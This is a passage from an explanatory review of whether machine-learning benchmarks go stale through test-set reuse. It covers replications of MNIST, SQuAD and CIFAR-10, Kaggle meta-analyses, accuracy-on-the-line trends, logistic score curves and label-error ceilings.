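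The published description of how the makers cropped, shrunk and centred the digits was vague. Yadav and Bottou wrote a first version of the program, compared its output with the known training digits, and corrected it until the two sets matched almost pixel for pixel. They then ran it on the lost test digits. As a check, they rebuilt the 10,000 public test digits. A neural network misclassified 0.82% of the originals and 0.81% of the rebuilt versions, so the rebuilding did not make the digits harder. The table gives the percentage error rates of ten models on the public and lost digits.

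| Model | Public 10,000 digits | Lost 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Convolutional network C | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional network D | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| Convolutional network B | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| Simple neural network | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 |

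All ten models do 0.1 to 0.4 points worse on the lost digits than on the public ones. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swap ranks, and the models in each pair were 0.04 points apart on the public digits. For most methods, the settings that worked best on the public digits also worked best on the lost ones.

Yadav and Bottou think that repeated use of the public digits affected the absolute error rates, but conclude that the damage is "far less severe than feared". Overfitting may not explain all of this small rise. The nearest-neighbour method, which labels a digit by looking up the most similar training digits, has very little to tune, and its error rose too. The public digits are also not a perfectly random sample of the 60,000. About half come from 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, whose writing is unusually clean.

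They suggest that rankings stay reliable longer than error rates because researchers compare models on the same digits. Suppose one model makes 200 errors on the 10,000 public digits and another makes 170. Taken separately, each count is uncertain by nearly 30 errors either way, so the difference looks weak. But if both models miss the same 160 digits, only 50 digits separate them, and the better model gets 40 of those right while the other gets 10. That difference would remain significant at the 95% level even as one of about 4,500 such comparisons. By contrast, after only 50 experiments, the uncertainty in a single model's error rate grows to half a percentage point either way, too much to separate 2.0% from 1.7%. The calculation assumes that researchers fix all the comparisons in advance, so it does not rule out the attacks in the previous section.

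### Rebuilding a reading test

All three of these benchmarks use images. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated the test on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. In SQuAD, a model reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and answers a question by picking out a few words from it. The F1 score measures how well those words overlap with the answers people gave, from 0 to 100. Between 2016 and 2020, the best score rose by more than 40 points.

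SQuAD suits a replication well because its organisers kept the test answers secret and entrants had to upload their programs to a public platform. Miller and colleagues could therefore rerun more than 100 of those programs exactly as submitted. For new questions, they took 48 unused articles from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD had drawn on, using the text as it stood in June 2016, when SQuAD came out. Crowd workers wrote 7,938 questions about these articles, with the same instructions and screen layout as in the original.

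The new scores differed from the old ones by only 1.5 points on average, and by less than 2.7 points for 95% of the models. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 0.92 points on the new one. This rate held all the way up the leaderboard, whereas Miller and colleagues expected overfitting to make the gains level off among the best models. The 0.08-point shortfall could still be a sign of mild overfitting, but that would account for at most about 8% of the progress on the old test.

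SQuAD also has a development set with public answers, which entrants used heavily for tuning. All but three models scored about the same on it as on the secret test set, so developers did not overfit much even with unlimited access to the answers.

Scores fell far more when the source of the text changed. Miller and colleagues had workers write similar questions about New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The models' average scores fell by 3.8 points on the Times articles, 14.0 on the Reddit posts and 17.4 on the Amazon reviews. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each source themselves, and their scores fell by at most 3 points.

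### Over one hundred Kaggle competitions

A Kaggle competition provides fresh data without anyone rebuilding a test set, because the final ranking uses examples that were not used for the public leaderboard. If Kaggle has split the data at random, both sets come from the same distribution, so any difference between a public score and a final score comes from overfitting or sampling error.

Blum and Hardt had examined one such contest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and final scores in over one hundred contests. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though entrants had checked their progress against the public scores throughout. Most exceptions were contests with small test sets, where chance alone can produce large differences, or contests whose data was not split randomly into public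 and final sets.

This study covers many more kinds of data than the four replications, but its test sets were reused less heavily. Miller and colleagues point out that these contests were smaller and had not been studied intensely for years by a whole research community. A typical contest ends within a few months, while researchers had been working on CIFAR-10 for almost ten years when Recht and colleagues tested it.

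### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Nobody knows how much each developer in any of these studies had relied on the test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) controlled this directly. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training, such as how fast the model learns. The textbook method is to choose them on a separate validation set, but some well-known projects choose them on the same data they use to report results. For example, Google did this with BERT, an influential language model, on GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

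The experiment used five tasks and eight model designs for each. The tasks were CIFAR-10, a small artificial variant of MNIST called MNIST-1D, and three from GLUE: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). One run went as follows:

1. Split the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
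2. Draw 30 random combinations of hyperparameters.
3. Train a model with each combination and score all 30 on both the validation and the test set.
4. Pick the best model by validation score and the best by test score, and compare their test scores.

With 30 runs for each design, there were 36,000 trained models in total. The inflation is the difference between the two test scores in the last step. The table compares the average inflation with the standard error of a single score, which is the typical effect of chance on a test set of that size.

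| Task | Test examples per run | Average inflation (points) | Range across the eight designs | Standard error of one score | Pairs of designs that swapped rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.3 | 1 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 2.1 | 0 |

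Tuning on the test set inflated the average score of every design, on average by between half a standard error and one standard error. This is almost nothing on CIFAR-10, because its test set is large. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, tuning on the test set and tuning on the validation set picked the same model, so there was no inflation. Fregonara and colleagues also tested the selected CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 images that Recht and colleagues had collected. On these images, the models tuned on the test set scored 86.1% and those tuned on the validation set scored 86.2%. The small advantage from tuning on the test set had disappeared, as expected if it came from adaptive overfitting.

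The ranking barely changed when every design got the same treatment. On three tasks it was identical under both methods. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent designs swapped places, and the difference between them was much smaller than the normal variation from run to run. The best design was the same on all five tasks.

A ranking can become misleading when only one competitor tunes on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues let each design in turn tune on the test set while its rivals used the validation set. In 18 of 40 cases, the design overtook at least one rival it should not have beaten. They also cite a 2026 audit of leaderboards for models that predict how drugs behave in the body, where a single model reached the top ranks after being deliberately tuned on the test set. Reusing a test set seems to do little harm to a ranking as long as everyone does it to a similar degree.

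The main limit of the experiment is that each search tried just 30 random combinations and used their scores only to pick the final one. The union bound from the previous section therefore applies, and on 11,040 examples it puts all 30 scores within 1.8 points of their true values with 95% probability. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the practical risk is smaller than worst-case theory predicts, but the worst case involves long chains of choices that build on one another, which their experiment did not include. They acknowledge that random search is a weak way to adapt to a test set, and that methods that learn from earlier results, including a person adjusting settings by hand, could overfit more. They repeated one MNIST-1D design with 100 combinations and larger test sets, and the inflation stayed small, but this too was a single round. In contrast, the history of CIFAR-10 consists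 of thousands of searches, many of which started from the winners of earlier ones.

The eight CIFAR-10 designs had scores so far apart that even the unfair comparison barely changed their ranking, so its stability is weak evidence. All five tasks also involved choosing between classes, and Fregonara and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that overfitting may be worse in regression, where a model predicts a number.

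### Which benchmarks get a replication

The four replications show that a benchmark can survive years of heavy reuse, but not how often benchmarks do, because researchers did not choose these benchmarks at random. Recht and colleagues picked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because they were popular, their makers had documented how they collected the images, and code for many models was public. Miller and colleagues picked SQuAD partly because they could rerun every submission. If a benchmark's gains had stopped carrying over to real use, it might well have lost its users, and then nobody would have spent months rebuilding it. The Kaggle study has less of this selection bias because it includes contests that nobody would have thought worth replicating. Recht and colleagues called for more data from benchmarks where adaptive overfitting does occur.

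The choice of models has a similar effect. The teams could test only models that still ran, which for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were mostly well-known designs with published code. Other researchers had often reused these designs, and a design that scored well by luck would have been less likely to be reused. The tests mostly left out models from the many obscure papers that claimed a small improvement and were then forgotten, where one would expect the most overfitting.

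The new test sets are also too small to reliably rank models with similar scores. On the old CIFAR-10 images, the second- and third-placed models scored 98.1% and 98.0%. On the 2,000 new images, they scored 93.9% and 93.7%, a difference of about four images. The replications can confirm that a model several points ahead is better, but researchers often publish improvements of a few tenths of a point, and 2,000 images are too few to check most of those individually.

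## Do gains on one test set carry over to others?

Recht and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the new images against its accuracy on the old ones, and the points fell close to a straight line for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The slope of that line shows how much accuracy on the new test rises for each point gained on the old one, which a ranking does not show. Later researchers found similar patterns in very different data, but also found exceptions where better scores on one test set came with no gain on another, or even a loss.

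### What the slope means

With accuracies in percent, the fitted lines are

*CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7*
*ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2*

A CIFAR-10 model that scores 90% on the old images should therefore get about 79.4% on the new ones, and one that scores 95% should get about 87.9%, so a gain of five points on the old test corresponds to a gain of about 8.5 points on the new one. The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet, so both slopes are clearly above one.

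A slope above one means that the models with the highest old scores, mostly the later ones, gained more on the new images than on the old. If either benchmark had gone stale, the points at the top right of the plot would level off instead, as in the invented bird benchmark, where the climb from 90% to 94% brought no improvement on fresh photographs.

Part of this advantage, though, arises because the old test leaves less room for improvement. A model that goes from 96% to 98% on the old images halves its errors and gains two points. If it also halves its errors on harder images, where it was getting 10% wrong, it gains five points. This difference alone can make the slope in percentage points greater than one.

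### The probit scale

Percentages are awkward for fitting a line because they stop at 0 and 100. The CIFAR-10 formula gives a model with a perfect score on the original test set only 96% on the new images, and it gives a model that guesses among the ten classes −56%. Recht and colleagues found a better fit on the probit scale, which has no upper or lower limit. The probit of an accuracy is the point that has that share of the area to its left under a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.87% becomes 3. A rise from 97.7% to 99.87% therefore counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 84.1%.

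The table converts some of the scores from the previous section.

| Benchmark | Model | Old and new accuracy (%) | Fall (points) | Old and new probit | Fall (probit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4, 95.5 | 2.9 | 2.144, 1.695 | 0.449 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5, 85.2 | 8.3 | 1.514, 1.045 | 0.469 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (smallest) | 83.3, 67.9 | 15.4 | 0.966, 0.465 | 0.501 |
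| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9, 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.950, 0.589 | 0.361 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5, 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.164, −0.151 | 0.315 |

In percentage points, the weakest CIFAR-10 model lost five times as much as the best one. On the probit scale, all three lost about half a unit, and the differences between them are within the sampling error of 2,000 images. On that scale, a line through the best and weakest of the three has a slope of 1.04, and a line through the two ImageNet models has a slope of 0.94. The slope of 1.69 is therefore not good evidence that later models cope much better with new images. The evidence against staleness is that late gains did not fade on either scale.

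In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) compared straight-line fits for 66 ImageNet models. The worst-fitting model is 4.4 points off the line when accuracies are plotted as plain percentages, but only 1.0 point off on the probit scale. Two joined straight segments fit the percentages almost as well as the probit line does, so the bell curve that defines the probit scale may have no special significance.

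### Lines on other kinds of data

New images from the same source are a mild test. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under larger changes. They trained more than 3,000 models and scored each on a test set from the same source as its training data and on others from different sources. The table shows how well a line fits the probit accuracies. An R² of 1 means all points lie exactly on the line, and 0 means the line does not help predict the second score from the first.

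| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new images | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
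| Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | Photographs from cameras at other sites | 63 | 0.536 |

The wildlife row covers only models trained from scratch. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line, with a tighter fit (R² of 0.881).

On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same line as modern networks when scores on the new test set were plotted against scores on the official one. If years of tuning had overfitted the networks to the official test images, they should have done worse on new data than a line through the older methods would predict. Stopping training early, or using as little as 1% of the training images, lowered a model's scores on both test sets but left it on the line.

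Some models did deviate from the CIFAR-10 line. Miller and colleagues had networks trained on ImageNet label CIFAR-10 pictures without any training on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy still dropped on the new images, but by less than the line predicted. This suggests that accuracy usually drops both because training on CIFAR-10 adapts a model to its particular source of pictures and because the new pictures are harder.

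### Retraining the same designs on different data

These experiments test trained models on new images from the same classes they were trained on. They don't show whether the network architectures work well only on the benchmark researchers used to develop them. Testing that requires training the same architectures on a different dataset.

Model designs rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, despite the datasets' different classes and image sizes. Kornblith and colleagues (2019), cited by Freiesleben and Zezulka, tested 16 ImageNet models on other image tasks and found that models with higher accuracy on ImageNet generally had higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 too. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) trained nine designs on CIFAR-10 from scratch. On average, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, though the scores of the best designs were too close to separate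 reliably.

Their main experiment used ImageNot, a dataset they made as unlike ImageNet as they could at the same scale. They started from LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned web images, and removed every class that occurs in ImageNet. They chose 1,000 unrelated classes, such as "cleats" and "batter", and took the 1,000 images per class whose captions best matched the dictionary definition. They did the matching with a language model that had never trained on ImageNet, and no person checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network could tell ImageNot pictures from ImageNet pictures with 97% accuracy, compared with 53% in the similar test on the old and new CIFAR-10 images.

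Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine model designs on ImageNot, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). They knew which ranking they might hope to see, so to avoid favoring it they fixed the tuning rules beforehand and gave every design the same budget. They planned to widen the tuning search only if a design failed to train, and in that case to widen it for all nine.

The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were far lower, about 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%, but the relative gains matched. The best design scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine, these ratios have a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets, and a line fitted to them has a slope of 1.01.

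If a design owed its lead to chance features of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, it should have lost that lead on ImageNot. The result is therefore strong evidence that a decade of competition on ImageNet produced better designs, not just higher ImageNet scores. But it covers only nine designs, which Salaudeen and Hardt chose because they were influential and popular. The many small improvements that researchers published between those designs might not have carried over as well.

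### Why would the points lie on a line?

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how a line could arise. Every image has a difficulty τ, and every classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets the image right if its skill exceeds the difficulty plus a random disturbance drawn from the standard bell curve. If the difficulties in a test set also follow a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², then difficulty and disturbance together follow a bell curve with variance σ² + 1, and

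*probit of accuracy = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)*

On any one test set, the probit is thus a straight-line function of skill. Eliminating s between an old test set (1) and a new one (2) gives

*new probit = u × old probit + v*
*u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1), v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)*

If the images in the two sets vary equally in difficulty, u is 1 and every classifier falls by the same amount, which is close to what happened on CIFAR-10. If the new images vary more in difficulty, u is below 1, as it seems to be on ImageNet.

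The model assumes that one number can describe a classifier's skill, so that the same images are hard for all classifiers. It does not explain why that should be true or what makes an image difficult. The graduate students who labelled the hardest CIFAR-10 images, for instance, did about as well on the new ones as on the old. Recht and colleagues present the model only as an illustration. In their 2018 paper, they had derived a line from a different model, in which a test set is a mixture of groups of images, so a good fit does not show which mechanism is responsible.

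Mania and Sra made weaker assumptions and checked them against data. Suppose three models get 60%, 70% and 80% of the old images right, and each gets everything right that the weaker ones do. The second model then gets 10% of the images right that the first gets wrong, and the third gets another 10% right that the second gets wrong. These two groups of images may be more or less common in new data. If both change in the same proportion, the two gains stay equal, and the three models stay on a line when their new scores are plotted against their old ones. If the first group grows to 40% and the second disappears, the models might score 50%, 90% and 90%, and the points would be far from a line.

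A line therefore requires stronger models to get nearly everything right that weaker ones do. It also requires that the shift not change too unevenly the share of images with each pattern of right and wrong answers. Among the 66 ImageNet models, the share of images that the weaker of two models got right and the stronger got wrong was always below 9%, and below 5% for three quarters of the pairs. If models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made their mistakes independently, that share would be 14%. For nearly every pattern of right and wrong answers among three models, the share of new images was also fairly close to the share of old ones, at about 0.7 to 1.4 times as large, give or take less than a percentage point.

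With shifts of this size and perfectly ordered models, the middle model in the example can be at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two. Mania and Sra constructed a case without the ordering in which models that scored 60%, 70% and 80% on the old data get 65%, 57% and 83% on the new data, so the middle model becomes the worst.

Their account fits ImageNet better than CIFAR-10, where the shares of some rare patterns more than doubled and the guarantee is weak. Even on ImageNet, the real points are closer to a line than the theory requires. Mania and Sra do not know why models agree so much, and suggest the cause could be the training data, the type of model or something else. Like the difficulty model, their argument shows how a change of source can lower scores without changing the ranking, but it does not explain why reusing the old test set did so little damage.

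Miller and colleagues proposed a third model, which treats the images of two classes as two clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. Changing the source of the images rescales the clouds and shifts them in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random shift hardly moves the clouds along the direction in which any given linear classifier separates the classes, so the probit accuracies stay near a line. But they should stray from it if the new source also changes the shape of the clouds, as ordinary random noise does. To test this prediction, the researchers added such noise to CIFAR-10 test images, and R² was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as real CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. They acknowledge that the model is much simpler than real images and does not fully explain why accuracies stay near a line under fog but not under noise.

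### Where better scores stop helping

The cloud model assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers rely on. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives an example where the two are related. Like the bird models that relied on scenery, a classifier trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts may label any animal on grass a cow. Relying more on this shortcut would raise its accuracy on familiar photographs but lower it on photographs of cows in the desert.

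Something like this may happen with Camelyon17, a collection of tissue samples in which a model must detect breast cancer. Hospitals stain and scan their samples differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals in the training data scored from 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the relation could reverse. They retrained only the last layer of trained networks, for different lengths of time and with a method that pushes copies of a model to rely on different features. For a given network, higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals often went with lower accuracy at the new one. They also found reversals, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets. When they pooled all the networks and kept only the models trained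 normally for ten passes through the data, the reversal was no longer visible in the plot. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases because their models were too similar. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can turn the correlation negative.

Whether the line appears also depends on the test data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) work out when a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears under those conditions. They find that most leading datasets for testing models on new sources still show the line, and conclude that these datasets lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. If so, the line is common partly because researchers have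 collected the kinds of data on which it holds.

A high overall correlation can also hide a large subset of images on which the correlation is negative. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system that was not in the training data. Accuracy on the old source and accuracy on the new one had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched the new images for a subset with the lowest possible correlation, and found 55,000 images with a correlation of −0.60. Models that did better on the old source tended to do worse on this subset. The overall correlation stayed positive only because these models gained far more on the remaining images than they lost on the subset.

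Chance does not explain the reversals, even though the search was designed to find them. The researchers measured the correlation on models that had played no part in the search, and random subsets of the same size still showed a positive correlation. Models that improved overall also did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, so the reversed images had something in common. The share of a dataset that could be reversed ranged from 6% of a set of sketches to about three quarters of the X-rays.

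Gains on ImageNet may stop carrying over to images from outside the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) retrained 19 ImageNet models on six practical tasks and tuned each one extensively. The table shows how many points, on a scale of 0 to 100, a model gained on each task for every extra point on ImageNet. It covers only models with ImageNet accuracy above 70%.

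| Task | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Classifying proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| Classifying satellite images | 0.00 |

Fang and colleagues showed that the eye-disease task, unlike MNIST, still had room for improvement, so a ceiling on scores does not explain its flat line. The winning Kaggle team had scored 0.936, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors. With larger images, more training data and more varied distortions of the training images, ResNet-50 reached 0.896, while ResNet-152, a deeper network that does better on ImageNet, reached only 0.890.

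These results seem to conflict with ImageNot, whose classes are also far from ImageNet's. One difference is the source of the pictures. Fang and colleagues found that the 12 datasets on which Kornblith and colleagues had seen steady gains from better ImageNet models all came from the web, as ImageNet does. ImageNet rankings may therefore be reliable for the sort of pictures people post online, whatever the classes, and less reliable for retinal scans. This would limit how far ImageNet's results apply, but it would not make the benchmark stale, because grading eye disease is a different task.

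More recent work also gives mixed results. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing disturbances, accuracy on disturbed images still rises with accuracy on normal ones. Larger models did better on the disturbed images, but their higher accuracy on normal images explained the whole advantage. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares the ImageNet accuracy of 56 models with their ability to detect images from outside their training classes. Detection improved as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of a standard ResNet-50, and declined very slightly beyond that.

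*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports the exception closest to the original task. It rescored models on ImageNet's own validation images with corrected labels. Among the less accurate half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the corrected ones. Among the more accurate half, the relation was weaker, and some models agreed with the corrected labels more often than the original labels did. Harder images cannot explain this, because the photographs were the same. The best models may have learned the original labellers' habits from the training set. That would raise their scores on any images labelled in the same way, including new ones, so it would not be adaptive overfitting. But late gains on ImageNet would still be a poorer guide to how well a model recognises objects.

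## How do scores change over time, and what can a nearly solved benchmark still show?

The best score on a benchmark tends to follow an S-shaped curve over the years. It stays near the bottom for a while, climbs steeply, and flattens out as it nears the top. Even steady progress produces this curve, because no score can exceed 100%, so the flat part doesn't necessarily mean that the benchmark has gone stale.

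### Why steady progress gives an S-shaped curve

A simple model uses the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1:

*score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·(C − D)))*

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steep the curve is. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Suppose a benchmark has D = 2 and a = 4, and the best model's ability rises by 0.55 every year.

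| Year | Ability | Score (%) | Gain (points) | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.2 | | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.55 | 90.0 | 40.0 | 9 |
| 4 | 3.10 | 98.8 | 8.8 | 81 |
| 5 | 3.65 | 99.9 | 1.1 | 735 |

Ability grew at the same rate throughout, and the number of right answers per wrong answer rose about ninefold each year. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that a breakthrough came in year 2 and that progress had almost stopped by year 5.

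The steepness depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can answer one can soon answer nearly all of them. If they range from easy to very hard, scores take longer to rise. With a = 2, the scores for years 0 to 4 would be 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90%. Recht and colleagues' model of image difficulty, in the previous section, has the same structure but uses a bell curve instead of the logistic function.

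The shape of the curve is therefore a poor guide to whether a benchmark is stale. The invented bird benchmark was stale, yet its published scores kept rising after accuracy on fresh photographs had stopped improving. A benchmark can also have a flat curve and still rank models correctly.

### How fast do records shrink?

Studying how the size of improvements changes requires long series of records, which few benchmarks have. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) therefore starts with speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. Across 1,731 world records in 25 categories, the relative improvements shrank according to a power law with an exponent of about −0.93. An exponent of exactly −1 would make the tenth improvement a tenth as large as the first.

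They then collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks, up to November 2021. They measured each improvement in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wrong to right answers, which rises or falls steadily when ability does in the logistic model. For the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements, the fit was roughly

*typical size of improvement number t = 0.21 × t^(−0.57)*

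On a benchmark where the best model gets 20% wrong, a typical first improvement would cut the error rate to 16.8%, while a typical tenth improvement would cut it only to 19.1%. Improvements vary widely around these typical sizes, and about one in fifty should still be ten times as large as recent ones.

Erdil and Sevilla tested the power law by predicting the last improvement on each benchmark, which they had left out of the fit. Its predictions were off by 10.6% on average, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 10.8%. They conclude that benchmarks clearly show diminishing returns, but that the series, with at most 13 improvements each, are too short to show what form those returns take.

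If the exponent were below −1, the improvements would add up to a finite total and the error rate would level off above zero. At −0.57 they add up without limit, so the fitted error rate heads towards zero. Erdil and Sevilla took this as weak evidence that benchmarks were "far from saturation". They also expected progress to slow closer to the limit, because most benchmarks probably have some errors that no model can avoid. The fit is based on the number of records rather than time, so it is a poor guide to how many years a benchmark will last.

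Their data are evidence against a simple account of leaderboards in which every new model is a random draw from the same distribution and a record is the luckiest draw so far. In that case, ten records would take about 12,000 draws, and each further record would multiply the total by about 2.7. If teams made the same number of attempts every year, the waits between records would soon become very long, but the actual waits are constant or grow slowly. This makes it unlikely that records come from lucky draws made at a steady rate, though Erdil and Sevilla point out that a fast-growing number of attempts could produce any pattern of waits. The majority-vote attack would not produce long waits either, because it combines many small gains from luck instead of depending on a single large one.

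### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark covers only part of the range of ability. An easy one can't separate today's best models, and old models all score near zero on a hard one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting the logistic formula above to all of them together. They gave each of 179 language models a single ability C, and each benchmark its own difficulty D and steepness a, choosing the values that best reproduce 1,324 published scores.

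The method depends on models being tested on more than one benchmark. If a model has scores on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, those scores link the two benchmarks and all the other models tested on either. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores the same, as does doubling both and halving the steepness. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), close to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

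A single number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores is 0.81, and for those with more than 25 it is 0.71. Some of the errors are systematic. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that companies optimise their models for different skills.

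The joint fit is also a partial check for staleness. If developers had overfitted one benchmark, later models should score higher on it than their results on other benchmarks predict. The generally good fit suggests that gains on one benchmark usually come with gains on others. But the fit could not detect inflation that affected all the benchmarks equally, because that inflation would count as higher ability.

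### What if scores have no natural units?

A critic can object that slopes and bends in these curves mean little, because a benchmark score has no natural unit. Unlike a metre, a point on a benchmark has no fixed size, since its value depends on which questions the makers included. Suppose 40 of the 100 questions on a chemistry test require reading a graph. A model that learns to read graphs may gain 40 points on that test, but it would gain only five if the test had five such questions.

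Combining many benchmarks helps only if their distortions cancel out, and they may not, because benchmark makers copy one another's formats and target whatever current models find difficult. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that it is unclear what an ability score of 3 means.

Even the straightness of their trend depends on the choice of ability scale. Replacing each ability C with exp(C) and adjusting the formula to match would predict exactly the same scores and keep the models in the same order, but it would turn steady growth into exponential growth. We cannot tell from the data which scale is the true one. This particularly affects claims of acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but their detector also reported acceleration 38% of the time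 on simulated data that had none.

A partial remedy is to tie the scale to a quantity with real units. Other researchers have measured how long people need for the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. The abilities in the joint fit predict the logarithm of this time with an R² of 0.85. By that conversion, an increase of 0.55 units a year means that task length doubles about every four months. But the times, too, depend on which tasks the researchers picked.

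The objection is weaker against the claim that benchmarks don't go stale, because that claim is about how models rank. Stretching or squeezing a scale changes every slope but not the order of the models. With the new CIFAR-10 images, too, the slope depended on whether one used percentages or the probit scale.

### Wrong labels lower the ceiling

The curve often flattens below 100% because some of the official answers are wrong. Suppose 5% of the official answers are wrong, and a model matches a wrong official answer only when it makes the same mistake. A model that knows every right answer then scores 95%. One that knows 98% of them scores about 93.1%, and one that knows 96% scores about 91.2%.

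The faulty key shrinks the gap between these two models only slightly, from 2 points to 1.9, but chance affects scores near 92% more than scores near 97%. If each model answered a separate sample of questions, telling them apart would take about 560 correctly labelled questions, or about 1,540 with the faulty key. Testing both models on the same questions avoids much of this increase, because both are marked wrong on most of the faulty ones.

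A model can score above 95% on such a test only by agreeing with some of the wrong answers in the key, either because it has learned the habits of the people who wrote the key or because it has seen the key. A higher score near the ceiling may therefore come from a model that is no better at the task. The relabelled ImageNet images in the previous section gave some evidence of this.

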